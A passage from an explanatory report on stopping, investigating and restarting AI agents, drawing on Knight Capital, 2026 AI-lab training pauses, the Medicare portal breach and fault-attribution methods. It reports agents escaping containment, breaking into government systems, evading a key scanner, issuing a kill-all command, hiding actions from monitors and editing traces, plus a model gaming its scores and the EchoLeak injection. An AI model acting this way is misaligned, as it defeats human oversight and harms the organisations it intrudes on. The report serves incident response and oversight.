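where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement 63 per cent of the time. The models therefore covered a little under half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. On whether a stop had been feasible, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.32. So the figure of 972 is firmer than its division into 340 and 632. Perez has no agreement figure at all for the further split between authority and technology.

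Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed, and changed five.

The count of 506 also depends on how Perez classed deepfakes and other harmful AI content spread through platforms. He treated them as cases of missing authority because, in his view, victims chiefly lacked someone with a legal duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. He also records that nobody can reliably screen such content before it appears, so another coder might reasonably have classed these cases as missing technology. If 190 of the 506 cases were reclassified this way, the two groups would be equal. The reversal for agents depends less on this choice, since two-thirds of the agent incidents involved physical harm.

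### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The database entries are too brief to show how a company fails to stop a program that it controls. The failure at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, is better documented. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The program contained no AI model, but people would have responded to it in much the same way if it had.

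Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. For a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on August 1, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, an old function that it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which disabled this automatic stop. Knight didn't test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

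Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded.

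Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy in some stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

As soon as the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the positions had grown evenly and had all reached that account, they would have passed the limit in under a second. The monitoring screen raised no alarm and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

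Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and none for responding to a serious incident. Its technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code was on those servers too, so incoming orders now started Power Peg there as well.

The team had tried a rollback on the running system before it knew which part was at fault. It could have disconnected the router from the market without a diagnosis. At $10 million a minute, ten minutes of investigation costs $10 million on average even if the chance of a fault is only one in ten, so by the halting rule any halt costing less than that was worth ordering. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12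 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement of the rule on controls over market access.

### Why people leave a switch alone

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. The escalator had a marked stop button, but nobody pressed it before a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later.

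Any rider was allowed to press the button, and it took no expertise. The case is unusual, though. In research Perez cites on security footage of public conflicts, at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten. The two riders who pulled at the man were willing to help but apparently didn't think of the button. People who have never used a stop control may not think of it in an emergency, which is a reason to include ordinary staff as well as engineers in the stand-down drill.

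A warning can be more likely to go unheeded when more people receive it, and Knight's 97 emails went to a group. Suppose ten people receive a warning and each has a 2 per cent chance of acting, because each assumes that a colleague will deal with it. The chance that nobody acts is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent. If the warning goes instead to one person who knows that it is hers to handle, and who acts nine times in ten, that chance falls to 10 per cent.

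Knight also seems to have separated the people who could see the problem from the people who could stop it. Senior staff could see the money at stake, technicians could change the router, and no procedure required either group to disconnect it. Staff in that position may spend the first minutes finding out who is supposed to decide.

People may fail to stop a system even when they have clear authority and a clear trigger. Airlines tell pilots to break off a landing and "go around" if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is still too fast at a set height. By a widely quoted industry estimate, pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings end safely, and each one makes the rule look less necessary to the crew. Someone who has often watched an AI agent recover from odd behaviour may likewise come to see the rule for stopping it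 as less necessary.

People may also trust the machine over their own observations, which is called automation bias. An employee who notices strange refunds may do nothing because the monitor shows no alarm, even though monitors miss many faults.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its review system could vet them. When reviewers have a long queue and some of the flags are false, they have an obvious temptation to dismiss flags too quickly.

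Fear of blame also discourages people from using a switch. For the retailer in the previous section, halting the refund agent was worthwhile once the chance of a fault passed 0.21. But if the employee on duty halts a healthy agent, everyone will know she did it, whereas if she leaves a faulty one running, people will probably blame the software. Suppose she would be blamed three times as much for the first mistake as for the second. If the chance of a fault is p, her expected blame is 3(1 − p) for halting and p for waiting, so she halts only if p is above 0.75. When p is between 0.21 and 0.75, she will leave the agent running even though the company would want it stopped.

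### What might get the switch used

Automatic shutdown has the most direct support, because it removes the hesitation. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. The SEC found that Knight should have linked its firm-wide limits to the router. It also judged that Knight could have prevented the losses by treating the 97 emails as part of its monitoring, or by having a second person check the installation. The SEC made these judgments after a single disaster, so they don't show how often such controls work.

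A warning is weaker than an automatic stop unless someone has to respond to it, as Anthropic's dismissed flags show. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a rule requiring a response, which OpenAI set for its own research in August 2026. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Teams that are still unsure are therefore expected to pause, whereas staff at Knight responded to uncertainty with more diagnosis.

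The rule requires paging three teams but doesn't specify who decides. It can also be slow. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause anything, which is longer than the 45 minutes over which Knight's losses occurred. Anthropic's newer monitor for its test environments acts sooner. When it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

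Perez's figures give at best indirect support for naming a person with authority to halt a system. People in institutions ordered most of the stops he found, and missing authority was the most common gap, but he mainly studied legal powers, not who is on duty inside a company. Knight and the arithmetic of shared warnings are stronger reasons to name someone. An operator can name one person for each shift, with a deputy, and state in writing that this person may halt the agent without asking anyone. Managers can decide afterwards whether to restart it.

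A promise not to penalise false halts would lower her threshold for halting. If the promise made a false halt a quarter as bad for her as a missed one, she would halt at a probability of 0.2, close to the retailer's own threshold. It should cover halts ordered on a listed sign or an honest suspicion. If it also covered careless halts, her threshold would fall towards zero, and the retailer would pay for many needless stops. The arithmetic shows the direction of the effect, but a company would have to observe its own staff to learn how large the effect is.

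### When AI developers stopped their own work

An AI developer that trains and tests its own models is both provider and operator, so it has undisputed authority to stop a system. OpenAI and Anthropic both used that authority in 2026, mostly during reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

Some of these stops came before the summer's incidents. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was gaming its scores and writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had none. Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let its own staff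 try a model built for long-running tasks, then paused access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

OpenAI's larger pause followed the intrusion into Hugging Face in July. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored that work piece by piece. OpenAI also attributes the wider slowdown to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber-attack ability. It paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned RL run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

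Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products did too. Under Perez's rule, the August pause wouldn't count as stopping the intrusion, because Hugging Face had already done so. The pause was meant to prevent another intrusion.

Anthropic's August pauses had a similar cause. On July 30, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, and on August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported another. Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. The pauses applied only to unreleased models. By August 31, both sets of evaluations and most RL had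 resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer monitor.

OpenAI paused training again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) associates the pause with agents that had probed government websites. But OpenAI's incident report, as described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), ties it to a research model that got out of a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. OpenAI had the authority to stop, but TechSpot also reports that its kill switch failed.

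This time OpenAI halted RL training and stopped using its most advanced models internally. The pause lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI changed its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. During the pause, it kept some agents running in teams to attack its own defences. These agents found ways to escape and reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it has since closed those routes.

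Monitoring can trigger a pause only if it detects what the system is doing. On October 22 two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, said that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

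Anthropic then delayed training its next model, although no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the training on November 30. The delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

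This is a weaker test of a company's willingness to stop, since a project that hasn't begun has no half-finished work to lose and no customers to disappoint, though delaying it still loses time in a competitive industry. Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to help build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that he had recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

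## What should happen between the halt and the restart?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when their paused work could resume, and other operators have little official guidance. Perez examined forty laws and other instruments on AI and found that none fully specifies what an operator must preserve after a halt or when the system may run again. The steps below draw on ordinary practice for security incidents. The example is the payment agent at the moment the employee pressed the button, with six payments at the bank and 40 in the queue.

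### The order of work

1. Confirm the stop at every halt site. As in the stand-down drill, staff don't rely on the control panel. They check the bank's own list of payments received and try the old credentials.
2. Find and close the in-flight actions. Staff list every payment that the agent started but didn't finish, and decide whether to cancel it, let it settle or compensate for it later.
3. Revoke credentials, including ones the agent never used. The halt cut off the bank login, but the agent may also have opened a file containing other passwords, and staff need to replace those too.
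4. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs anything.
5. Notify those affected, who here include unpaid suppliers, the people who received their money, the bank and the model's provider.
6. Diagnose the fault, and search older records for the same behaviour.
7. Repair the fault, keeping an untouched copy of the faulty version.
8. Restart in stages.

The steps can overlap. One employee can copy evidence while another calls the bank, and the first notices should go out before anyone knows the cause. But staff must save the evidence before they repair anything, and deal with the 40 queued orders before they restart.

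An opinion article in Gulf News advises deciding in advance who may stop a system and who may approve its restart. Technical staff know how to disconnect it, and business staff know what the interruption affects. Suppliers will press for payment during a long halt, so it helps if people can pay urgent invoices by hand. Otherwise, pressure to clear the backlog may determine when the system restarts.

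### Stopping fast without losing the evidence

Cutting the power is the fastest way to halt an agent, but it erases the computer's working memory, which can hold the best record of what went wrong. That memory may include the text the model was processing, orders not yet sent, and log entries not yet written to disk.

The severity of this conflict depends on where the halt takes place. If staff block payments at the gateway, the agent can do no more harm through payments, and staff have time to freeze the program and copy its memory and disk. Cloud companies commonly offer this kind of copy, called a snapshot. Freezing the agent is better than leaving it running behind the block, because a running agent keeps changing its own record. For example, many long-running agents replace older parts of their working text with a summary when the text gets too long.

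If the agent has another way to pay, it can keep making payments while staff take the snapshot. At one $250 payment a minute, a four-minute copy costs $1,000, which a company might reasonably accept to find the cause. If the agent is publishing customer records, staff should cut its power at once. A snapshot contains working credentials and personal data, so staff should encrypt it and never start it on a network that reaches the bank.

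Repairs also destroy evidence, but less visibly. If an engineer finds the outdated list of bank details at 14:20 and overwrites it with the correct one, the next payments will be right, but nobody will be able to tell whether a person, a scheduled job or the agent itself put the old list there at 12:54, or whether it will come back. Copying the whole application first avoids this. An operator usually can't copy the model, which runs on the provider's servers, but can ask the provider to keep that version available. The operator should also disable the agent's accounts rather than delete them, since deletion may erase their history.

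### What to save

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would reveal them. They divide causes into system factors, such as training and program code; contextual factors, such as the task and the web pages the agent opened; and cognitive errors. They use "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in how an agent handles information, without assuming that it thinks as people do.

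The table adapts their list to an operator's needs and adds a last row for what staff did during the response, which their own table does not cover.

| What to save | What it can settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether a later test uses the model that failed | The provider updates or retires the model |
| Sampling settings | How far chance could explain a different result on a second run | The program uses default settings and doesn't record them |
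| Full instructions and context | Whether the model received a wrong or hostile instruction, or lacked a fact it needed | The log keeps only the latest message |
| Tool calls and replies | What the agent did, and whether a tool returned bad data | The log records the call but not the reply |
| Memory | Whether something the agent stored weeks earlier affected the action | The agent overwrites it |
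| Permissions | Whether the agent got round its limits or acted within them | Staff revoke access without noting what it was |
| Configuration history | What changed shortly before the failure | A repair overwrites the old settings |
| Operator actions | Which effects came from the response and not from the fault | Nobody writes them down |

The sampling settings matter because a model can give different answers to the same input. It gives each possible next word a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often less likely words come up, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of draws. Even with both recorded, a model on a provider's servers may not reproduce its output exactly.

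The Knight Capital incident shows the value of recording operator actions. After technicians removed the new code from seven healthy servers, all eight were failing. Without a record of that change, an investigator could have concluded that the fault had been on every server from the start.

Ezell and colleagues also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An activity log doesn't always include this. If an agent works through a browser, for example, the log may not show that someone accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

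Providers also delete records after a set period. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the provider stores nothing unless the law requires it, so these operators have to rely on their own logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that the company can extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage from the start for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. Because the logs contain personal data, an operator can put a redacted version in its incident report and keep the full one for investigators.

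The paper's example of how missing records limit an investigation is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could say only that the assistant had either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from real requests or recognized them and complied anyway. The two failures might need different fixes. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and its outputs to determine which failure occurred and whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

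### What a model's own account is worth

If staff ask the agent why it paid the wrong accounts, its answer is new output that the model generates from whatever text it receives with the question. In a fresh session without the logs, the model has no record of the payments but may still produce a fluent explanation.

Reasoning text that the model produced before it acted is better evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning set out a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite research showing that such text doesn't always reflect what led to the output. Training can make this worse, because a model penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

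An incriminating explanation should count for more than a harmless-sounding one. In an invented example, a harmless explanation follows 95 per cent of harmless runs and 60 per cent of harmful ones, and an incriminating explanation follows the other 5 per cent and 40 per cent. If staff initially put the chance of a harmful run at 50 per cent, a harmless explanation lowers it only to 39 per cent, while an incriminating one raises it to 89 per cent. The same asymmetry holds whenever harmless explanations are common after both kinds of run. Investigators can still use either kind of explanation to find something to check against the bank's records.

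An agent may also have altered the records. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found in tests that, after someone raised an alarm, agents edited traces of their earlier activity to make it look harmless. The test agents ran without the usual safeguards, so this may be rare in ordinary use. But it is a good reason to prefer logs that the agent can't edit, such as those written by the gateway, the bank or another service.

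### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Notice to those affected is useful only if it arrives while they can still act. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental agent a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It copied internal files and unpublished statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

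The following dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) presents them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the access | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
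| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

OpenAI found the access only after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, when it searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other organisations its agents might have affected. An Anthropic manager told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had done a similar search of hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no comparable cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI's late discovery is why step 6 includes a search of older records. It is also a reason to keep them, since a log with a 30-day limit would have lost the events of June 19 by July 19.

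Late discovery left the weakness open for anyone else to exploit, and late notice kept it open longer. After documenting the access to a government server, OpenAI took 29 days to notify the server's owner. It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security officials heard of it nine days after the email.

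The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The September 10 email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But OpenAI's September 28 statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency relying on the first message might have seen no urgent reason to change its passwords.

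Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, considers the delay more troubling than the access. That seems right for the 29 days, which OpenAI could have avoided with a phone call. The first 54 days were partly a failure of detection on both sides. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

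OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. Its strategy chief later told the parliamentary hearing that OpenAI now monitors such tests in real time, and that this had allowed it to report another unauthorised access within 48 hours. Australia intends to make immediate reporting compulsory.

For the payment agent, a first notice could go out the same afternoon, and corrections can follow. It needs to cover only what happened, what the company doesn't yet know, and what the recipient should do now, such as ignore any message about changed bank details. Someone should phone as well as write, and ask for confirmation that a person has received the notice.

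### Cause found, or failure no longer seen

If the agent runs for a week after a repair without paying anyone wrongly, staff may call it fixed. That could mean they have found the cause and can make the failure appear and disappear by changing one thing, such as the list of bank details, or only that they have not seen the failure again.

A safeguard can stop a failure from recurring even if nobody has found the cause. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that responds to agents' incidents automatically, and scores containment and recovery separately from prevention. The paper counts prevention as a success if the system writes a rule that blocks the same incident in later runs. For the payment agent, such a rule might refuse payments to any account that changed in the past week. The rule would be useful, but it would leave the outdated list in place, and the list could cause another failure that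 the rule doesn't cover.

The cause of a failure will often stay unknown. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent". When the fault lies in a trained model, there may be no single line of code to correct. The operator may then have to restart the system knowing only that the failure has stopped appearing. This is weaker evidence than a cause that has been found and fixed, and the operator needs to know how much weaker.

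### How much a run of successes proves

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, an operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the agent fails less than once in 100 runs.

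A test of 300 clean runs is poor protection against a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in 2,000 runs and the repair does nothing, the chance of 300 clean runs is still (1,999/2,000)³⁰⁰, or 86 per cent.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that an unrepaired 1-in-2,000 fault stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 37% |
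| 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

If staff initially gave the repair a 50 per cent chance of working, they should still put the chance that it failed at 46 per cent after 300 clean runs. After 6,000 clean runs, they should put it at about 5 per cent. At one payment a minute, 6,000 payments take 100 hours.

Finding the cause greatly reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose the one-in-2,000 fault appears only when an invoice lists two currencies, and the old version fails on 40 per cent of those invoices. If the fault were still there, six two-currency invoices would all pass only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.6⁶), so six runs now provide about as much evidence as 6,000 did before. Staff can measure the 40 per cent failure rate only if they kept the faulty version to test. The six runs also provide no evidence about other faults.

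The rule of three also depends on conditions that a hurried test may not meet. The runs have to resemble real work, so 300 invoices from one supplier on one afternoon are weak evidence about how the agent will perform at the end of the month. Someone also has to check the results. If the checks find only half of all failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 6/n. Repeating the test weakens the evidence too. An agent that fails once in 100 runs has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing a 300-run test. If engineers make ten useless repairs and repeat the test after each, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40 per cent.

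### Restarting in stages

A staged restart collects the evidence while limiting the damage a remaining fault can do. The payment agent could begin with the gateway still refusing every payment. It would process real invoices and produce payment orders, which staff would compare with the payments they are making by hand. This stage puts no money at risk, but it can't reveal faults in how the agent handles the bank's replies.

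The company can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand after that. After n clean runs, the failure rate is plausibly no higher than 3/n, so a next stage of m runs should produce at most about 3m/n failures on average. If each stage doubles the total, m equals n and the expected loss is at most about three wrong payments, or $750. Starting from 300 clean payments, the company would pass 6,000 after five such stages. To limit the expected loss to one payment per stage, it could add only a third to the total each time and would need 11 stages. This works for losses the company can absorb, but staff should keep approving by hand any action where a single failure could expose every customer's data.

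Staff should write down in advance what would halt the agent again. A return of the original failure should always do so, even if average results look good, because it shows that the repair didn't work. Someone other than the person who made the repair should approve each stage, since Knight's faulty installation went ahead with no second check. Lifting the halt and starting the agent should be separate acts, as ISO requires for machines.

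### The 737 MAX and OpenAI's long-running model

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

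By then the fleet had made roughly half a million flights, so the crash rate was about one in 250,000. Crashes were too rare for test flights to be a practical way of showing that a repair had worked. An unrepaired fleet would complete 1,000 test flights without a crash 99.6 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, it would take 750,000 crash-free flights to show with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate had fallen.

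The 737 MAX's return to service in November 2020, after 20 months, therefore depended on knowing the cause. Investigators knew that MCAS had acted on a single sensor, so the revised software compares two and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never with more force than the pilots can overcome. Test crews could deliberately create the sensor failure and observe the result. The FAA also required new pilot training and a test flight for each stored aircraft before it carried passengers again. These measures did not cover other faults. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing.

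OpenAI had less evidence to rely on when it restored its own staff's access to the long-running model it had paused. The model's main failing was its persistence. In one test it was told to post a result only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its network restrictions, then published the result. In another case a scanner blocked a digital key, so the model split the key in two and reassembled it where the scanner wouldn't detect it. The model described this as a way round the scanner in both its comments to the user and its reasoning text, so its account matched its actions in this case.

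OpenAI found that part of the cause was that the model followed its instructions less reliably as runs grew longer, and further training improved this. The rest of the repair was meant to catch failures. A new monitor follows the whole run instead of single actions, and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then reran a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of reruns or the share caught, and it acknowledged that a rerun may not repeat the original failure.

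One missed action was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill. The command did nothing because it timed out, but that is not a good reason to consider a miss minor.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. A report like this can cover only what the company is able to detect. OpenAI did not yet know that its agent had entered the Medicare portal a month earlier, during separate training and evaluation work.

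The FAA could demand much stronger evidence because the cause was a specific piece of software and a failure could kill everyone on board. OpenAI was restoring limited access for its own employees, who could pause the model mid-task, which is impossible with a plane in flight. A restart that relies on catching failures is defensible under those conditions, but it would be much harder to defend for an agent that pays suppliers overnight with nobody watching.

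## How can investigators tell a model fault from an application fault?

The 737 MAX returned to service because investigators had traced two crashes to a program that relied on one sensor. Fault attribution in AI-driven software similarly means working out which part of the system, or which combination of parts, caused a failure. The answer determines who can repair it, since only the provider can change the model and only the operator can change the application. Sometimes the model and the application each work well enough separately and fail only when combined.

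### Eight places where a fault can sit

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that runs the model. It usually belongs to the provider as well, so a fault on the provider's side isn't always a fault in the model. Five more layers make up the application: instructions, retrieved data and memory, tools, permissions, and orchestration (the code that passes work from one agent to another). The last layer is the user's input, which comes from outside the system.

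The payment agent shows how a fault in any of these layers can lead to the same wrong payment.

| Layer | Typical symptom | How it could send money to the wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same kind of mistake appears in every application that uses the model | The model swaps two digits when it copies a long account number |
| Serving infrastructure | Quality drops at busy times or after maintenance | The server cuts off the end of a long invoice, so the model uses bank details from an earlier one |
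| Instructions | A consistent mistake begins when someone edits the instructions | The instructions say to take bank details from the supplier's latest email |
| Retrieved data and memory | The output faithfully matches a source that is wrong | The application supplies an outdated list of bank details |
| Tools | The agent's order is right but the result is wrong | The dispatch program drops the zeros at the start of an account number |
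| Permissions | An action succeeds that the application should have refused | The agent edits a supplier's bank details, then pays the new account |
| Orchestration | Each agent does its own task correctly but the result is wrong | The code passes on one supplier's invoice with another supplier's account |
| User input | The failure follows particular invoices or senders | A fraudster submits an invoice with his own account number |

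The bank's record of the payment looks the same in all eight cases. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that one symptom can have several root causes.

Faults in the system that runs a model are easy to mistake for faults in the model itself, because an operator sees only that the answers have become worse. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) cites a provider's study that sorted 156 serious incidents in running language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that computes the output, and operations. None of these categories refers to what a model learned in training.

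### Checking both sides of the model

The easiest test uses only the log. Investigators compare the account number that the model received, the number it wrote in the payment order, and the number that the application submitted to the bank. In the incident at 13:59:30, all three numbers matched but were wrong because the application had supplied an outdated list. The model copied from that list correctly, so a better model would have paid the same wrong accounts.

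When a bank receives the wrong number from an AI system, investigators can use the log to find where the number changed. If the model received the right number but wrote a different one, the fault is probably in the weights, the serving infrastructure or the instructions. If the model wrote the right number but the bank received a different one, the fault is in the tools. This test requires a log of the model's full input, and many logs contain only the output.

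In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is to trace a failure when inputs are missing from the record. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems and had an AI model search each record for the step where the failure became inevitable. The model found the right step in 30 per cent of cases with the full record, 19 per cent without the inputs, and 17 per cent without the inputs or the description of the system.

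A log can show where the wrong number first appeared, but often not why. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that poor checking of results strongly predicted failure in its agents' runs, but Cemri and colleagues found poor checking frequently in successful runs too. Investigators who find a skipped check in a failed run still need to know whether performing it would have changed the outcome.

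### Replaying the failure with one part changed

To find out, they can run the recorded case again on an isolated copy of the system, with a different version of one layer.

Investigators first replay the incident repeatedly without changing anything, to establish how often the failure recurs. If the system fails on 18 per cent of runs, there is a 14 per cent chance that ten replays will all succeed, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the fault has gone.

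Investigators need to keep everything fixed except the layer under test, including the invoices, the sampling settings and the replies from tools. Recorded replies work until the changed system makes a request that the original never made. The real bank can't answer that request, so investigators need a simulated bank, which may lack something that mattered, such as a hold on the supplier's account. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats as a separate question whether a reconstructed case is close enough to the original to analyse.

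Investigators then restore one layer at a time to the last version known to work. *CARE* (2026), which describes how to improve customer-service agents from their own failures, varies the model, the instructions and the tool interface independently where feasible. If it can't isolate a cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". A wrong label would do damage, because retraining a model to fix a tool's fault teaches the model to work around the broken tool.

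When investigators change one step in a run, they also need to replay the run from that step without the change, as a control. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* describes how *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a run to a given step and compares a changed action with the original one. Suppose that correcting step 5 leads to success in 45 per cent of replays. If the run also succeeds 40 per cent of the time when it resumes from step 5 without the correction, most of the apparent improvement is luck.

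A repair can also succeed without fixing the source of the failure, as *ReplayRCA* acknowledges. A final check against the supplier register would stop the wrong payments but leave the outdated list in place.

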